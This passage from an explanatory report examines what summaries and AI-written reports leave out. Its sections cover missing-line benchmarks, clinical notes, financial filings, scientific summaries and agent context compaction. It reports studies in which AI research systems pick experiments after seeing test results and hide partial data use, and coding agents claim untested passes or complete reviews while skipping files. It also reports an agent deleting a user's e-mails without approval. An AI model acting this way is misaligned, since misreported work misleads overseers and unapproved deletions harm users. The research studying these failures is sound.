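Gaps are easiest to find when the complete version is available. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. A simple program could solve this task perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. No model scored above 40% on the software changes.

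Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the software changes. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which relates pieces of text to one another, has nothing to attend to where a line is missing. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%. This supports their explanation but isn't much of a remedy, since whoever inserts the placeholder already knows where the gap is.

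All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The test also covers only deleted text, and Fu and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure whether models notice omitted reasoning steps or missing evidence.

Fox and colleagues set a harder task, in which models compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The two describe the same facts in different words, so matching lines doesn't work. They took correct notes and removed, added or altered one fact in each, then tried eight ways of asking a model to judge the notes. When a note contained something false, the model rated it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, it did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

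People may not share this weakness. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did both steps in a single prompt and let the model reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of commercial products, reports that the thresholds for raising a flag don't carry over to real notes and have to be reset for each product.

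### When only knowledge reveals the gap

Someone who checks the consultation transcript can find the fact that the note left out, but no similar record exists for a control that nobody ran. Even a complete log of the tutoring evaluation would list only what the evaluator did, so only someone who knows how such studies work would notice that it lacked a comparison group.

A reviewer can see a wrong item on the page and challenge it, but has to think of a missing item before asking about it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models reviewed answer lists with both kinds of error planted in them. On lists built from simple rules, the models flagged wrong items 30 percentage points more often than they raised false alarms on correct lists. For missing items, the difference was 9 points, which could be chance.

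Chen and colleagues also compared judging single items with writing out a complete list. Models received 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.93 when it judged the words one at a time and 0.67 when it listed all the words that fit. With reasoning switched on, it scored about 0.98 on both tasks.

Reasoning helped less when there was no short rule to apply. In one experiment, models had to write a set of tests for a program from a description of what it should do. Reasoning narrowed the gap between judging and writing for Claude Opus 4.8 but didn't close it, and it didn't help GPT-5.1. Working out which controls a study needs seems closer to this task than to finding double letters. So a model might never mention that the tutoring report needs a comparison group, even if it would agree at once when asked.

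Direct evidence about missing controls is scarce. Zubeldia and colleagues left missing controls out of their benchmark because a correct answer is hard to establish. The closest result is Litvak's finding that the only planted errors every system missed were deletions.

### Papers by AI scientists

Few researchers publish a full record of how they did a study, but software that does research can keep one automatically. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers about the results. The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. The systems had to develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" by a hidden rule, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red shape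 in fourth place.

Luo and colleagues looked for four failures. A system might test its method on easy benchmark datasets, let test data leak into training, report whichever metric looks best, or choose which experiment to report after seeing the test results.

To detect leakage, an experiment on two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that hadn't seen the answers should then score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system peeked at the test data in its 20 runs, but Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once and The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, three of them with perfect scores. In all six runs, the system had used only part of the supplied data or had made up its own. Agent Laboratory's paper didn't disclose this, and neither did some of The AI Scientist v2's papers.

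A faithful summary of such a paper could report a perfect score against a previous best of 80%. Only the code and logs show that the system never ran the full test it was given, a fact that reverses the verdict on the paper.

Luo and colleagues also found clear evidence that the systems selected experiments after seeing the results. Each system scores its own experiments to decide which one to build on or report. The researchers gave this scoring step five experiments whose training, validation and test results all ranked them in the same order. They then reversed the order of the test results and left the training and validation results unchanged. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

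Someone who reads only about the winning experiment can't tell how many others there were, so they can't judge how likely it was that one would win by luck. If five worthless methods each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one will pass about 23% of the time.

The evidence for the other failures was weaker. The AI Scientist v2 chose 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best previous scores, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, regardless of difficulty. Neither system seemed to pick metrics to flatter its results, though the order of the metrics in the instructions affected the choice.

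Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect these failures. For each one they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and told Gemini 2.5 Flash what to look for. The model judged the projects from the paper alone, and also from the paper with its logs and code:

| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
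|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless. Adding the logs and code raised the overall F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75.

The study's design may explain part of this contrast. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they edited the code and logs. If they left the paper unchanged, no auditor could have found the flaw by reading it. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model now. A newer one would probably find more in the logs, but it couldn't find evidence that a paper doesn't contain. Results might also differ with human auditors, and other AI scientists may leave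 out different things.

False alarms also limit how useful a flag is. Suppose that 5% of projects have one of these flaws and that it is always fatal. A flag from the auditor that saw only the paper would raise the chance of a flaw to 5.3%. The reader described earlier, who loses 100 by accepting flawed work, should reject a project only if that chance is above 9.1%, and so would ignore the flag. When the auditor has logs and code, a flag raises the chance to about 12%, so the reader should reject flagged projects, which lowers the expected loss from 5 to 3.9.

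### Agents' reports and their own logs

When a coding agent finishes a task, it writes a report for the user, while the software around it keeps a log of every action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in 5,115 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of the other actions were probably unimportant, since a typical session had 59 actions and few users want to read about each file the agent opened.

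Some reports, however, claimed results that the agent had done nothing to obtain. In one, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, but according to the log it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them.

When an agent departed from its plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more than the log. The report might therefore imply that the agent ran a control that it had planned but skipped. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared only the order of broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running code, so they didn't show that reports misstated any particular step.

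In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) directly studied one kind of skipped step. They asked agents based on 12 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files and explain how they had scoped the review. Each collection contained one to four planted defects. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

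| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but they warned their readers. The other two groups of incomplete reviews contained no such warning and made up 80.4% of the total. That share ranged across models from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6.

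Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. These figures imply that in about four out of five misses, the agent hadn't read all the relevant lines.

The rates come from only five collections and may be higher than in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and complicated, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Still, users describe similar experiences. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misrepresenting its own actions. One user found that an agent hadn't updated one of 15 files, though it said it had. These reports can't show how often agents misrepresent their work overall.

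### What a checklist can recover

A checklist of expected steps gives a summarizer specific things to look for. The summarizer can look for the passage that answers "Which pupils served as the comparison?" instead of trying to answer the general question "Is anything missing?"

The list has to be fairly complete. In the experiment with clinical notes, a checklist of about 25 items that the model wrote from each transcript scored 0.65 at telling notes with an omission from complete ones, hardly better than the best ordinary judge at 0.63. A list of about 62 facts scored 0.82. But when the researchers flagged every note that didn't fully cover the longer list, they also flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no real note includes everything said in a consultation. A long checklist for studies would have the same problem, since every report leaves something out. The method with 2.7% false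 alarms avoided this by flagging only when a critical fact was missing.

A checklist also reveals a missing step only if someone thought to list that step. Any checklist for evaluating a school programme would include a comparison group, but it might not include whether the sixth class sat the same exam as the others, which someone who knows the school would have to ask.

Finding the gap doesn't show whether it is fatal. In the tutoring case, that depends on the scores of untutored pupils, which nobody collected. A summary can therefore only identify the missing comparison and the data that would settle the question.

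A checklist doesn't help when a report falsely claims that a step took place. For the incomplete file reviews, a reader who asked "Did the agent read every file?" would have found support for a yes in more than half of the reports. Only the log could show that the agent had skipped some files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that agents give the evidence for each claim and list the checks they haven't yet done. Each skipped check would then appear in a sentence that a summarizer could keep. The researchers haven't tested whether such reports would change readers' decisions.

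## Results kept without their qualifications

Even when a report states its own flaw, summarizers often keep the result and drop the sentence that limits it.

Suppose the tutoring evaluator had written that scores rose by 6 points among pupils who finished the programme, and that most of those who left had been falling behind. "Pupils who finished the programme gained 6 points" would be a true summary, but the district official could easily misread it, because readers tend to assume things are normal unless told otherwise. An official who trusts the summarizer may even take the omission as evidence that there was no problem with the pupils who left, assuming the summarizer would have mentioned one.

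A result can mislead in this way even if it is exactly right and applies to every pupil. If reading scores rose by 6 points while maths scores fell by 8, the district may not want the programme.

### Investment decisions made from summaries

Lee and colleagues measured how often summaries of company disclosures change an investment decision. They used the section of 300 quarterly filings in which management explains the results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. All came from large American companies in the S&P 100 index. GPT-5.4-mini, instructed to pick the most material facts, compressed each text into 20 bullet points of one fact each. The summaries were about 4% as long as the originals.

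The readers were two other language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each read the disclosure, either in full or in summary, and estimated how likely it made three outcomes for the company's shares over the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% (bearish), a gain of more than 5% (bullish), or something in between (neutral). Lee and colleagues averaged three readings and treated the most likely outcome as the decision. A *decision flip* occurs when the summary leads to a different decision from the full text.

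Counting flips misses smaller shifts, so they also calculated the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the changes in the three probabilities. If the full filing gives 20% bearish, 50% neutral and 30% bullish, and the summary gives 10%, 30% and 60%, the probabilities change by 10, 20 and 30 points, so the distance is 0.30. The decision also flips from neutral to bullish.

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so some decisions would change without any summary. To measure this, Lee and colleagues had the models read the full text again. The first row of the table shows how often the decision changed:

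| What the model read | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| One summary merged from two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| A summary written with instructions to keep qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, chosen by checking the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| The text with low-information words deleted (LLMLingua) | 49.8% | 59.7% |

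Plain summaries of filings changed the decision more than four times as often as rereading did. The average total variation distance tripled, from 0.050 to 0.153. In a smaller test with limits from 5 to 40 bullets, raising the limit moved the probabilities closer to those from the full text, but the decision still changed much more often than with rereading.

Decisions also depended on which model wrote the summary. When four models each wrote plain summaries of the same company filings, the summaries from any two models led to the same decision only about 75% of the time on average. Some models' summaries tended to make readers more bullish about a company, and others more bearish.

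### Which facts went missing

To find out why decisions changed, Lee and colleagues split the filings into single facts and had a language model sort them into three groups. Headline facts, such as a rise in revenue, carry the main investment signal. Context facts are qualifiers, such as a comparison, a caveat or an offsetting loss. The third group is boilerplate.

Qualifiers made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. At that rate, a list of 20 bullets would have about two qualifiers, compared with five if facts were selected proportionally. A qualifier was therefore only about 30% as likely as any other fact to get into the summary.

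That is a strong bias, but "any other fact" includes both headlines and boilerplate, and summarizers may drop boilerplate even more often than qualifiers. The 30% figure therefore shows that qualifiers do badly overall, mostly because headlines take their place, but not that they do worse than harmless details.

Lee and colleagues then added some of the omitted facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. When they restored qualifiers from the filings, 37% of the flipped decisions changed back to match the full-text decision, compared with 16% to 19% when they restored the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. Adding almost anything reverses some flips, partly because a close decision can change on any rereading, so the difference between these figures is more informative than the 37% alone.

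The other 63% of flips remained even with the qualifiers restored. Some may be due to missing headline facts, but the experiment had no condition that restored only those. The summary's wording or order could also matter, since a restored qualifier may have less influence at the end of a list than beside the result it qualifies.

The pattern was weaker for earnings calls. Restoring qualifiers reversed 33% of flips, while restoring the other facts reversed 19% to 27%. Lee and colleagues explain that the transcripts are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullets and the summaries kept most of the context. Plain summaries still flipped about a quarter of decisions on calls. If few qualifiers were missing, most of those flips must have had another cause.

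### Asking for the qualifiers

For the simplest remedy, Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.4-mini to keep whatever a reader needs to interpret each point, such as the comparison that gives a number its meaning. Flips on filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, although the summaries stayed almost the same length.

Besides changing how qualifiers were treated, these instructions told the model that a reader would make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgment from the bullets, and that the summary should lead to the same judgment as the source. Part of the improvement may therefore come from telling the model about the reader's decision, as in Hsu and Tan's decision-focused summaries. Separating the two effects would require a prompt that asks for qualifiers without mentioning the decision.

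For earnings calls, the new instructions made so little difference that it could be chance. When Lee and colleagues had Gemini choose from five outcomes instead of three, the instructions made no difference for calls: 30.7% of decisions flipped with or without them. For filings, the improvement was larger, with the share of decisions that flipped falling from 36.0% to 18.7%.

In the more elaborate remedy, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each summarize the same document using the new instructions. An AI agent then looks for places where the summaries differ, searches the source for the relevant passages, and chooses the summary that exaggerates less. The agent isn't allowed to edit either summary, because in early trials editing tended to separate results from their context again.

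On a Lockheed Martin earnings call, executives said they couldn't yet put a number on the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defence system, and couldn't rule out further losses on older programmes. GPT-5.4-mini's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out both qualifications, although the model had instructions to keep important qualifiers. DeepSeek's summary kept both, and the agent chose it. Gemini was neutral after reading the full transcript or DeepSeek's summary, but bullish after reading GPT-5.4-mini's.

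Checking the source reduced flips to 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls. These rates are lower than for plain summaries, but not significantly lower than for single summaries written with the new instructions. The agent's choices led to fewer flips than choosing one of the two summaries at random, though only the difference for calls (18.5% against 22.2%, with Gemini as the reader) was statistically significant. For the filings, the extra work raised total computing costs by only $2.38, from $6.69 for plain summaries to $9.07.

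Even with the best method, about one decision in five still differed from the one based on the full text. Lee and colleagues used the full-text decision as their standard without asking human analysts or checking what the shares later did, so a flip shows that a summary changed the decision, but not that it made the decision worse. A model reading a long filing may miss things, and a good summary could help it. In a separate test with a commercial forecasting system, predictions from the checked summaries had a correlation with actual returns 8.3% higher than predictions from the full disclosures. The correlation for plain summaries, calculated from the same figures, was about an eighth lower than for the full disclosures.

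A summary with no room for a qualifier can at least point to it. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much a summary leaves out matters less than whether readers can recover the missing context. Writing "Scores rose by 6 points, assuming the pupils who left were typical (see page 9)" adds about ten words and shows the official where to look.

### Scientific findings that become too broad

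Qualifiers often limit who or what a scientific finding applies to. A trial might show that a drug worked better than a placebo at two doses, over 26 weeks, in one group of patients. Without those limits, the result becomes a claim that the drug works.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how often models make this kind of change. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. Two experts checked each original and summary for any of three features:

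- A *generic* claim describes a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense claim extends a result beyond the people in the study, for instance by changing "reduced" to "reduces".
- An action-guiding claim recommends something, such as a treatment or a policy.

They counted a text as "generalized" if its conclusions had at least one of these features. A third person coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the experts.

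Overall, the odds of being generalized were twice as high for summaries as for the original abstracts. The models differed greatly on a set of 100 medical abstracts, only 20% of which were themselves generalized.

| Model | Generalized summaries, simple request | With an instruction to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
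| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that Claude models were an exception because none of them differed significantly from the abstracts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this conclusion rests on a very small difference, since its summaries were generalized almost exactly as often as those of ChatGPT-4.5, which the study counts among the models that did differ.

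Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized summary, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might have made it more likely, as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Or the instruction may have been too vague to help. A model that changes "reduced" to "reduces" hasn't obviously introduced an inaccuracy, so a request for accuracy doesn't clearly rule out the change. Lee and colleagues got better results on filings by naming the kinds of detail to keep.

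Temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's wording is, also seemed to matter. At zero, the least random setting, the odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower than at 0.7. People who use a chatbot's website often can't change the temperature.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the full articles with summaries that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalized than the articles. The odds of generalized conclusions were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so it doesn't show how Claude would have compared with the experts. Writers of university press releases might also have exaggerated more than these experts did.

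### Broader, but not always misleading

Some of these changes could mislead a doctor. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and did not affect body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease. The summary left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a general assurance of safety.

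Other changes seem harmless. In another pair, the original said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The study counts this as a broader claim because it changes the past tense to the present, but few readers would act differently. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether such a change is a mistake depends on what one thinks a summary is for.

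Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad claims can be justified. They checked only whether the original text had made the broader claim, not whether the evidence supported it. The study therefore measures how often models widen a claim, not how often they drop a qualifier. A summary can keep the dose, the duration and the patient group and still count as generalized because of one present-tense verb. A summary written in the past tense can count as restricted even if it omits a fatal weakness.

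### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models released in 2026. The results above come from models that were current in early 2025 or before and don't show a steady trend. ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the older ChatGPT-4o, but each successive Claude model in the table did worse.

Newer research suggests why models might still generalize. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models, including ChatGPT-5, consistently rated generic scientific claims higher than laypeople did. A model that rates "parental warmth is protective" as more credible than people do may be more likely to omit the limits on that claim. But rating a sentence is a different task from writing a summary, and models' ratings of importance were already a poor guide to what their summaries kept.

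In the closest newer study of summaries, *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main problem for all three models. A claim that has become too broad would probably count as unsupported, but so would an invented number, and a missing caveat might not count at all.

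There is also evidence that models can be careful when requests are more specific. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered structured questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers. They left out some points that experts had included, and different models tended to leave out the same ones, but most omissions were differences of emphasis or detail. A question such as "What are the study's limits?" gives the qualifications their own answer, so the model doesn't have to choose between them and the headline result.

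Sometimes the text a model is given to summarize already lacks the qualification. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one language model on papers from a small set of journals. In some fields, the model judged the main result stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. Many papers are behind paywalls, so a summarizer may have only the abstract. If the authors admit a serious weakness only in the discussion, even a verbatim copy of the abstract would omit it.

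### When one reviewer is right

A result's qualification can also appear in a different document. Suppose ten people review the tutoring report. Nine like the programme and find the report clear. The tenth runs the script and writes that it skips a class. Someone could leave out the skipped class and still accurately summarize the reviews as overwhelmingly positive.

The nine reviewers who didn't report the flaw probably never opened the script, so their silence is weak evidence that it was correct. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting a real fatal flaw and a 1% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist, and that 5% of reports have such a flaw. If exactly one of ten independent reviewers reports a fatal flaw, the chance that it is real rises to about 18%. That is above the 9.1% at which the reader from the earlier examples should reject a report, so this reader should side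 with the one reviewer or, better still, open the script and count the classes.

Research on merging documents has mostly looked at opinions rather than errors. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten policy and technology questions and tested 18 language models as summarizers. An automatic judge, trained on ratings from 3,600 other people, estimated how well each summary represented each opinion. The summaries systematically represented minority views less well. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, though the correlation for the best general-purpose model was only about 0.20.

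Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, studied whether summaries of film reviews show where critics disagree. Critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting, of about 40% of the films in the collection. Models combined each film's reviews into one summary, and GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 10 how clearly the summary showed the disagreements. With a prompt designed for combining texts, GPT-5 scored 6.66 and the small model LLaMA-3B scored 1.18.

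Aghaebe and colleagues also tried settling the disagreements between reviews before the model wrote anything. They reduced each review to a list of verdicts, such as "plot: good" or "pacing: bad", and calculated the set of verdicts that differed least from the reviews overall. The model then turned that set into prose. The step mainly helps weaker models. Adding it before the combining prompt raised LLaMA-3B's score to 6.55 but lowered GPT-5's to 5.35.

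It could also drop the tenth reviewer's objection. If the method adds up the differences, calling the tutoring calculation sound disagrees with one reviewer, while calling it unsound disagrees with nine. The method would therefore choose "sound" before any language model could mention the script. That may be reasonable for film reviews, where nobody can prove that the pacing is bad, but anyone can check whether a script skips a class.

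The usual idea of fairness doesn't solve this either. Aghaebe and colleagues rewarded summaries for accurately showing how common each opinion was. By that standard, one reviewer out of ten should get about a tenth of the summary. But if that reviewer has found a fatal flaw, a summary meant to help someone decide should probably start with it.

Editors at academic journals and conferences do a similar job when they write a meta-review, which combines several reviews of a paper and recommends whether to accept it. In *LLMs as Meta-Reviewers' Assistants* (2024), people judged models' drafts partly by whether they included the weaknesses that were *common* across the reviews, but *all* the missing references that any reviewer had mentioned. By these criteria, a draft could lose credit for omitting a missing reference that only one reviewer mentioned, but not for omitting a fatal flaw that only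 that reviewer mentioned.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, reports that when reviewers fundamentally disagree, models often write a diluted compromise instead of taking a defensible position. But in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025), a model acting as meta-reviewer relied heavily on the reviewers' overall scores, especially strong rejections, and often neglected the text. A lone reviewer who gave the lowest possible score might therefore have a large influence on the result, while one who gave a middling score and described the fatal flaw in the fourth paragraph of the review might have almost none. Neither source tested a case in which only one reviewer had found a real error.

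### How many of the lost qualifiers were decisive?

Of these studies, only the financial one reran a decision after restoring what the summary had left out. The decision had flipped for 31.5% of filings. The share of these flips that were reversed was 18 to 21 percentage points higher when qualifiers were restored than when other facts were. This suggests that missing qualifiers changed the decision in roughly 6 filings out of 100. Lee and colleagues restored several qualifiers at once, so in some of these cases no single qualifier may have been decisive.

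The study also doesn't count the decisive qualifiers that the summaries kept. Losing them in 6 filings out of 100 is a fairly good record if the summaries kept enough of them to protect the decision in another 50, but a terrible one if they protected it in only one other filing. The strong claim, that summaries lose decisive details more often than comparable harmless ones, depends on this missing number.

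A researcher could use the same materials to test whether a qualifier is decisive. The researcher could delete one qualifier from a full filing, have the models read the rest several times, and call the qualifier decisive if the decision changed more often than it does when the models reread the unaltered filing. The researcher would do the same with harmless details of similar length, then check which of the qualifiers and details appear in a summary of the complete filing. For medical research, doctors could read either the original dulaglutide conclusion or LLaMA's version and say whether they would prescribe the drug to a particular patient.

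## Summaries of summaries and what survives them

A qualifier that gets into one summary can still disappear from the next. Suppose the tutoring report did state that its average covers only five of the six classes. A district officer condenses the report to two pages, an assistant condenses those to a paragraph, and the superintendent cuts the paragraph to one line for the school board. If each of them has a 0.8 chance of keeping the point about the missing class, and their choices are independent, the chance that it reaches the board is

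0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

For the board to have a 90% chance of seeing the flaw, each writer would have to keep it in the summary nearly 97% of the time. The reader in the earlier examples loses 100 by accepting a flawed report. Relying on the third summary instead of the first raises that reader's expected loss from 1 to 2.4.

A later writer can restore the point only by going back to the report. An assistant given two pages that omit it might guess what the average covers, but would probably guess all six classes.

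### Why the loss slows down

The calculation unrealistically gives every detail the same chance of surviving each stage. Suppose instead that half of a report's details always survive and the other half are fragile, with a 60% chance of surviving each stage. The first summary still keeps 80% of the details, but the third keeps 61% instead of 51%, because most of the details that reach the later stages are ones that always survive. Only 22% of the fragile details are left by then.

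In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash play the telephone game. They gave the model an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and told it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and this continued for 100 steps. They ran 100 of these chains and tracked 26 details.

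On average, 8.8 details survived, or 34%. Two thirds of the details disappeared within the first 20 steps, and the number then settled at about nine. A constant rate of loss ending at 34% would have left about 21 details after 20 steps. When the model finally rewrote the text for a human reader, it recovered almost none of the lost details.

The city's name survived in every chain, and the cost of the plan usually did too. Half of the hedged statements disappeared in a single retelling. The article's doubts about the plan came from a councilman who called the timeline unrealistic, warned that the budget was likely to increase, and cited a parks project that had overrun by 40%. Claims, hedges, quotations and percentages all had survival rates below 25%. A reader at the end of the chain would probably learn that the city was spending $4.7 million on libraries, but not why anyone objected.

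This test used one article and one model. The instruction gave no length limit, but the text shrank to about 50 words. In a separate experiment, people rated the final texts of such chains as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from the final texts.

### How an agent compacts its history

AI agents now write summaries of summaries routinely. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and an agent that works for hours can easily exceed that limit. *Context compaction* replaces the agent's history with a summary so that it can continue:

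1. The agent works, and its history grows. The history contains the user's instructions, the agent's own messages and the output of the tools it has used.
2. When the history nears the limit, the software that runs the agent asks a model to summarize it. This is usually the same model that is doing the task.
3. The software discards the old history and starts a new one with the summary and an instruction to continue.
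4. The agent carries on from the summary, and its history grows again.
5. At the next compaction, the model summarizes the earlier summary along with the new work.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such software starts compaction at 90% to 95% of the limit. After step 3, the agent can still reread any files it has saved but has no other access to what the summary left out.

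Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, compacted histories of 100,000 tokens into summaries that were on average 182 times shorter. At that ratio, this report would become a couple of paragraphs.

### Deleted e-mails

Wang and colleagues studied side constraints, their term for a user's instructions about how to carry out a task, such as showing the user every e-mail before sending it. Without that instruction, the agent still has the task of sending e-mails but may do it in a way the user has forbidden.

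One test was modelled on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's e-mails. An agent based on gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, was asked to suggest which of 460 e-mails in an inbox to delete. The user told it, "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction the agent deleted nothing. After compaction the user told it to keep going, without approving any deletions, and it deleted e-mails in 30 of 100 sessions.

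In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had dropped the instruction. The agent deleted e-mails in 37% of the sessions whose summary dropped the instruction and in 8% of those whose summary kept it. The 100 sessions came from only 20 compacted histories, each continued five times with a different phrase such as "Go on", so they provide less evidence than 100 separate runs would.

When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 sessions. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and deleted e-mails at the same time. Keeping an instruction made the agent more likely to obey it, but didn't guarantee obedience.

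### How many instructions survive

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints and inserted them into long histories of chats, work with software tools, and online research. They compared eight ways of compacting these histories. An automatic judge decided whether each constraint was still in the result, and it agreed with a human annotator on all 50 results that both checked.

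On average, 17% of the constraints survived, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. Two of the eight methods didn't ask a language model for a summary. One kept only the last five turns of the history and the other deleted low-information words, and they preserved almost nothing. Without these two, the average is about 23%. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest summarizer in the test, averaged about 50%.

GPT-5.4-mini, given a prompt that reserved a section for "Constraints & Preferences", kept 98% of the constraints in the research histories but only 7% in the chats. The chats were partly artificial, because the researchers had joined more than 100 separate conversations to make each one long enough. A summarizer could easily miss that an instruction from the first conversation still applied, even one that began "For the rest of this session". But survival was also low for 126 instructions that people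 had written in real requests for software changes, where none of the six methods tested kept more than 28.6%. GPT-5.4-mini was not one of the six.

Length and position both affected survival. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120b kept a constraint in the tool-use histories, using the prompt with the section for constraints:

| Where the user gave the instruction | History of 50,000 tokens | History of 100,000 tokens |
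|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle of the history | 70% | 57% |
| Last message | 81% | 80% |

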